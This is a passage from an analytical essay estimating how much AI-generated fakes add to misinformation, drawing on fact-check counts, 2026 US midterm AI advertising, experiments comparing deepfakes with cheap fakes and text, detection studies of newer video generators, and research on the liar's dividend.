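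If people would have made 210 other fakes without AI, the total would still have been 1,361. If all 210 AI fakes were additional, the total without AI would have been 1,151, so AI raised it by about 18 percent (210/1,151). If half were additional, the increase would be about 8 percent (105/1,256). In March 2026, when the AI share peaked, the increase could have been anywhere from zero to 25 percent.

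Changes in EDMO's totals can't narrow this range. Between June 2025 and June 2026, articles on AI content rose from 147 to 210, while all other articles fell from 1,355 to 1,151. AI fakes may be replacing other fakes, but the same shift could occur if fact-checkers, who have limited staff, spent more time on AI fakes and had less for everything else. The Google survey has a similar problem. The proportion of claims that relied on images did not rise when AI images surged in 2023, which is consistent with AI images replacing other images, but that proportion also depends on what fact-checkers chose to cover.

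Science Feedback's samples don't depend on those choices, and they suggest that AI fakes may be adding to the total amount of misinformation. Between spring and October 2025, misinformation rose from about 20 percent to 25 percent of sampled posts on TikTok and from about 8.5 percent to 12 percent on YouTube. It stayed roughly stable on Facebook, X and Instagram. AI also had its largest share on TikTok and YouTube, but the team did not measure AI content in the spring, so nobody knows how much of the growth came from AI. A change in method could also account for some of the rise, because only TikTok and YouTube gave the team access to their data interfaces for the October collection.

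### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By far the largest figure for political AI content comes from advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing the journalism institute Poynter, that political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

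This total includes both harmless and deceptive uses. Fortune reported in October that campaigns used AI for purposes ranging from replacing stock footage to making deepfakes. An AI image of an anonymous family or factory serves the same purpose as a stock photo, and few viewers would take either as a record of a particular event. One of the ads, by contrast, showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a speech that never took place.

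By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it. This doesn't measure deception either, since an ad with an undisclosed AI-generated factory in the background may mislead nobody. The $187 million is an upper limit on spending on the deceptive ads among these videos, and campaigns would probably have spent much of that money on advertising anyway.

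## How far people believe each kind of fake

The last number in the formula is the share of viewers deceived, which researchers estimate by showing people fakes in online experiments. To isolate the effect of AI, they have to present the same false claim as a cheap fake and as a deepfake, and randomly assign viewers to one or the other. Few experiments do this, and most compare deepfakes with text or genuine video.

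### Cheap fakes against deepfakes

Hameleers (2024) found in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* that people rated deepfakes as less credible than cheap fakes with a similar anti-immigration message. Neither kind seemed more credible than the same disinformation in text. But Hameleers describes two experiments in which participants saw cheap fakes and deepfakes "respectively", so each kind apparently had its own experiment. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to see one kind or the other, and differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

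Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Credibility*. In spring 2023 they randomly assigned 802 Austrian adults to see one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four used a genuine interview in which she stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe. One group saw it with an accurate caption. The other three saw a caption claiming that she had admitted only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. Of these three, one group saw the unaltered video, another saw it with audio spliced in from her other interviews, and the third saw a deepfake. For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded an invented statement and the app Reface changed her lip movements to match.

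Participants then rated the post's credibility, their agreement with the false claim that she favours prioritising Christian refugees, and her integrity. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
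| Spliced audio, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The article's text gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and overall average fit 2.73, so the printed figure is probably a misprint.)

The deepfake was the least credible version, yet people who saw it believed the false claim more than people who saw the genuine post. The spliced clip also raised belief, and the small difference between the two could easily be chance. The false caption alone raised belief by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Only the deepfake significantly lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity compared with the genuine post, but the difference between the deepfake and the spliced clip was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI did more damage than splicing. The experiment measured belief with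 only one question, worded much like the post, and found no effect on three broader questions about the EU and refugees.

An out-of-context video can also be more credible than an AI image. In December 2023, Hameleers and van der Meer showed 982 Americans false news stories with text alone, an AI-generated still image or an out-of-context video (*Beyond textual disinformation*, 2026). For a story about a peace deal between Putin and Zelenskyy, participants found the video version more credible than text alone and, by a smaller margin, more credible than the AI image version. For a story that a missile had hit MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014, the format made no difference. Hameleers and van der Meer conclude that out-of-context video can work as plausible evidence, especially on polarising issues, but they did not test AI video.

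Cheap fakes are not reliably more believable than text either. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, in which edited videos were no more credible than text or a still image. The videos could still mislead people when other users appeared to endorse them.

### Deepfakes against text and audio

The largest experiment comparing deepfakes with other formats also found little difference. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made new deepfakes of American politicians with industry partners and a professional actor. In autumn 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people a Facebook-like news feed. For some participants, the feed included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in that year's Democratic presidential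 primary. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the scandal deceived 42 percent of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44 percent who heard it as audio and 42 percent who read it as text.

In the experiment, video was no more convincing than a written story, which makes it less likely that AI video would be much more convincing than edited video. This supports the premise that polish matters little, though text is not a cheap fake in the sense used here.

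In a second task, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21 percent identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent identified one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. Lucas argues that this limits the harm, because the more scandalous a fake is, the fewer people believe it. That may be true of scandals, but misinformation doesn't have to be shocking. The AI doctor who recommended honey on YouTube, for example, said nothing that would have made viewers suspicious.

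An Irish experiment also suggests that quality matters. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools he could find online. Each of the 443 participants saw two true stories and a fabricated one about an Irish politician, either Simon Harris or Mary Lou McDonald. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*, reports that 6 percent of participants "remembered" the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 percent after homemade audio or video and 25 percent after a deepfake from a paid service.

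The groups behind those figures were small, which makes it uncertain whether a better deepfake would generally plant four times as many false memories as text. With at least four versions to compare, the groups averaged at most about 110 people, and 6 percent of 110 is about seven. The other results were inconsistent. The paid deepfake reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23 percent, but audio alone reduced it by 31 percent, and the fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. (The paper's abstract gives the largest reduction as up to 20 percent.) Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were "not consistently more effective than simple text".

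The paper's second study, with 300 people, checked whether the fakes had done lasting harm and did not test the gap again. It took place a week later, after the researchers had told participants which stories were false. They found no measurable lasting changes in beliefs or memories.

Earlier research is just as mixed. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) found 22 experiments and surveys published up to April 2024. They counted only six that compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. Two of the six found that deepfakes produced no more false memories, two found them no more credible than text, and two found them more credible and vivid. The review also describes an experiment by Ahmed and Chua in which people were more willing to share deepfakes than cheap fakes or fake audio. More sharing would increase the number of people who see each fake,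 even if the proportion deceived stayed the same.

### Clips from newer generators

These experiments are all limited by their clips, which were made with tools that are now several years old. Most also showed each fake once and measured its effect immediately. Many featured well-known politicians, so viewers could compare the clip with what they already knew about the person. They would have less to compare it with if it showed an unknown candidate or an invented doctor.

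Newer studies use much better video, but they mostly test whether people can tell that a clip is AI-made. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 silent, five-second clips of people speaking in public, using seven systems released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. Viewers recognised 52.6 percent of these fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent in two other collections that rely more on techniques such as face swaps and lip-syncing. The collections differ in content as well as technology, so better generators may not account for the whole difference.

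The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is an overstatement, since the same viewers recognised 76 percent of the genuine clips as genuine. Viewers who were guessing would have accepted fake and genuine clips equally often.

Other studies point the same way:

| Study | Who judged what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?* | 973 US adults; silent everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, mixed with real footage | 62.5% correct overall |
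| *Synthetic Realities* (2026) | 87 viewers; 18 real clips and 18 made with Veo 3 and other tools | 60% correct overall, 43% for clips generated from text alone |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) | Three reviewers per clip; about 16,000 generated and 1,800 real videos of crises | 60.3% correct on generated clips, 71.9% on real ones |

In the crisis study, reviewers recognised 68.6 percent of the clips from open-source generators as fake, but only 52.9 percent of those from closed commercial ones. Reviewers could answer "uncertain", which counted as incorrect, so the fakes they missed include some they did not judge to be real.

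People in these tests knew that some clips might be AI-made, and someone scrolling through a feed may be less suspicious. Xue and colleagues also asked participants how certain they were of each answer. Those whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share the videos and more likely to classify them as human-made.

None of the four studies compared AI video with a cheap fake of the same claim. In a test of real against AI video, old footage with a false caption would count as real, and viewers accepted more than 70 percent of real clips in the two studies that report this separately. Out-of-context media therefore still look more authentic, but the footage may not show what the caption claims. In the Austrian experiment, the relabelled interview was more credible than the deepfake, but it didn't show von der Leyen making the false statement. A modern generator can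 produce footage that fits the claim and that about half of viewers take for real. This is a good reason to expect AI to add more deception now than it did in the older experiments, though these studies don't measure how much.

### Harm without belief

A fake can do damage even when viewers doubt it, as Paris said of the early pornographic deepfakes. Political deepfakes can do similar but milder damage. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) studied this in the United States and the Netherlands in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. Their experiment involved more than 3,000 adults and ran for about a week in 2021, according to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

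Researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Participants found both deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the deepfakes but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

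The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician beforehand, partly because opponents already gave the politician low ratings. Sceptics expect fakes to work mainly on people who already agree with the fake's message. The experiment's results on belief don't contradict this, but the experiment does show that a fake can change feelings outside that group.

Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people may remember seeing and hearing the words but forget why they doubted them, which would make a fake's influence grow with time. In the US and Dutch experiment, however, the damage to reputations had mostly faded by the end of the week. Repetition might make the damage last, since American participants who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi.

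This kind of harm doesn't seem to depend on AI. The US and Dutch experiment compared deepfakes only with genuine speeches, so it can't show whether a cheap fake would have done as much harm. In the Warren experiment, the deepfake hurt her image only slightly more than fake audio or text, and not significantly more than an ordinary attack ad. Weikmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Dan in which fakes hurt a fictitious politician's reputation regardless of how they were made.

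### The liar's dividend

The formula includes people who believe fakes, but people are also deceived when they reject something genuine. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain from this. A politician who calls a genuine video a deepfake may benefit even if viewers only become unsure whether it is real.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found that dismissing a real story as misinformation can work for politicians of any party. In their experiments, people read or watched reports of real embarrassing statements by former politicians, and some then read the politician's response. When the evidence was text, a politician who called the story misinformation won more support than one who apologised or said nothing. The results for video were inconclusive. A general warning that nobody can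 tell what is true any more did not help the politician, though there were some signs that blaming political opponents did. As of May 2024, Schiff and colleagues considered denials of video less believable than denials of text.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring their words. Each participant saw one of two politicians, then read a statement in which that politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 after the denial, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the denial were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

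But that suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Apologizing also meant admitting to being drunk at work, which may have lowered the ratings in the comparison group. Every group read a response, so the experiment can't show how much the lie raised ratings and how much the confession lowered them.

Sometimes the public dismisses genuine footage without any prompting from the person in it. On 15 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a video showed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, joking about rumours that he was dead. People claimed that the video was AI-generated and that he had died. Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues report in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (2026) that the detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI, and that other images and videos of the event confirmed the footage. They also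 found that false claims about the war increasingly involved calling authentic media AI-generated.

Sceptics reply that such denials predate generative AI and that partisanship mostly determines who believes them. Barari and colleagues found strong evidence of partisanship when they showed people genuine recordings. When the clip showed Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a post-election deal, 50 percent of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats thought it was authentic. For a clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats. Party loyalty can't explain why half of the Republicans still doubted a recording that embarrassed an opponent.

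People judge actual deepfakes in a similar way. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a March 2024 tweet containing an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, supposedly ordering an attack on civilians. Most people distrusted the recording because it conflicted with their politics, and only 10.3 percent of comments suggested it might be AI-generated.

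Partisanship doesn't explain the German result, because the participants were unfamiliar with the American politicians and could not vote for them. Nor does partisanship rule out the possibility that AI makes denials more persuasive. People have always been able to deny a written report without AI, but video used to be harder to deny. The people who dismissed the Netanyahu video could point to the many AI fakes of the war already circulating.
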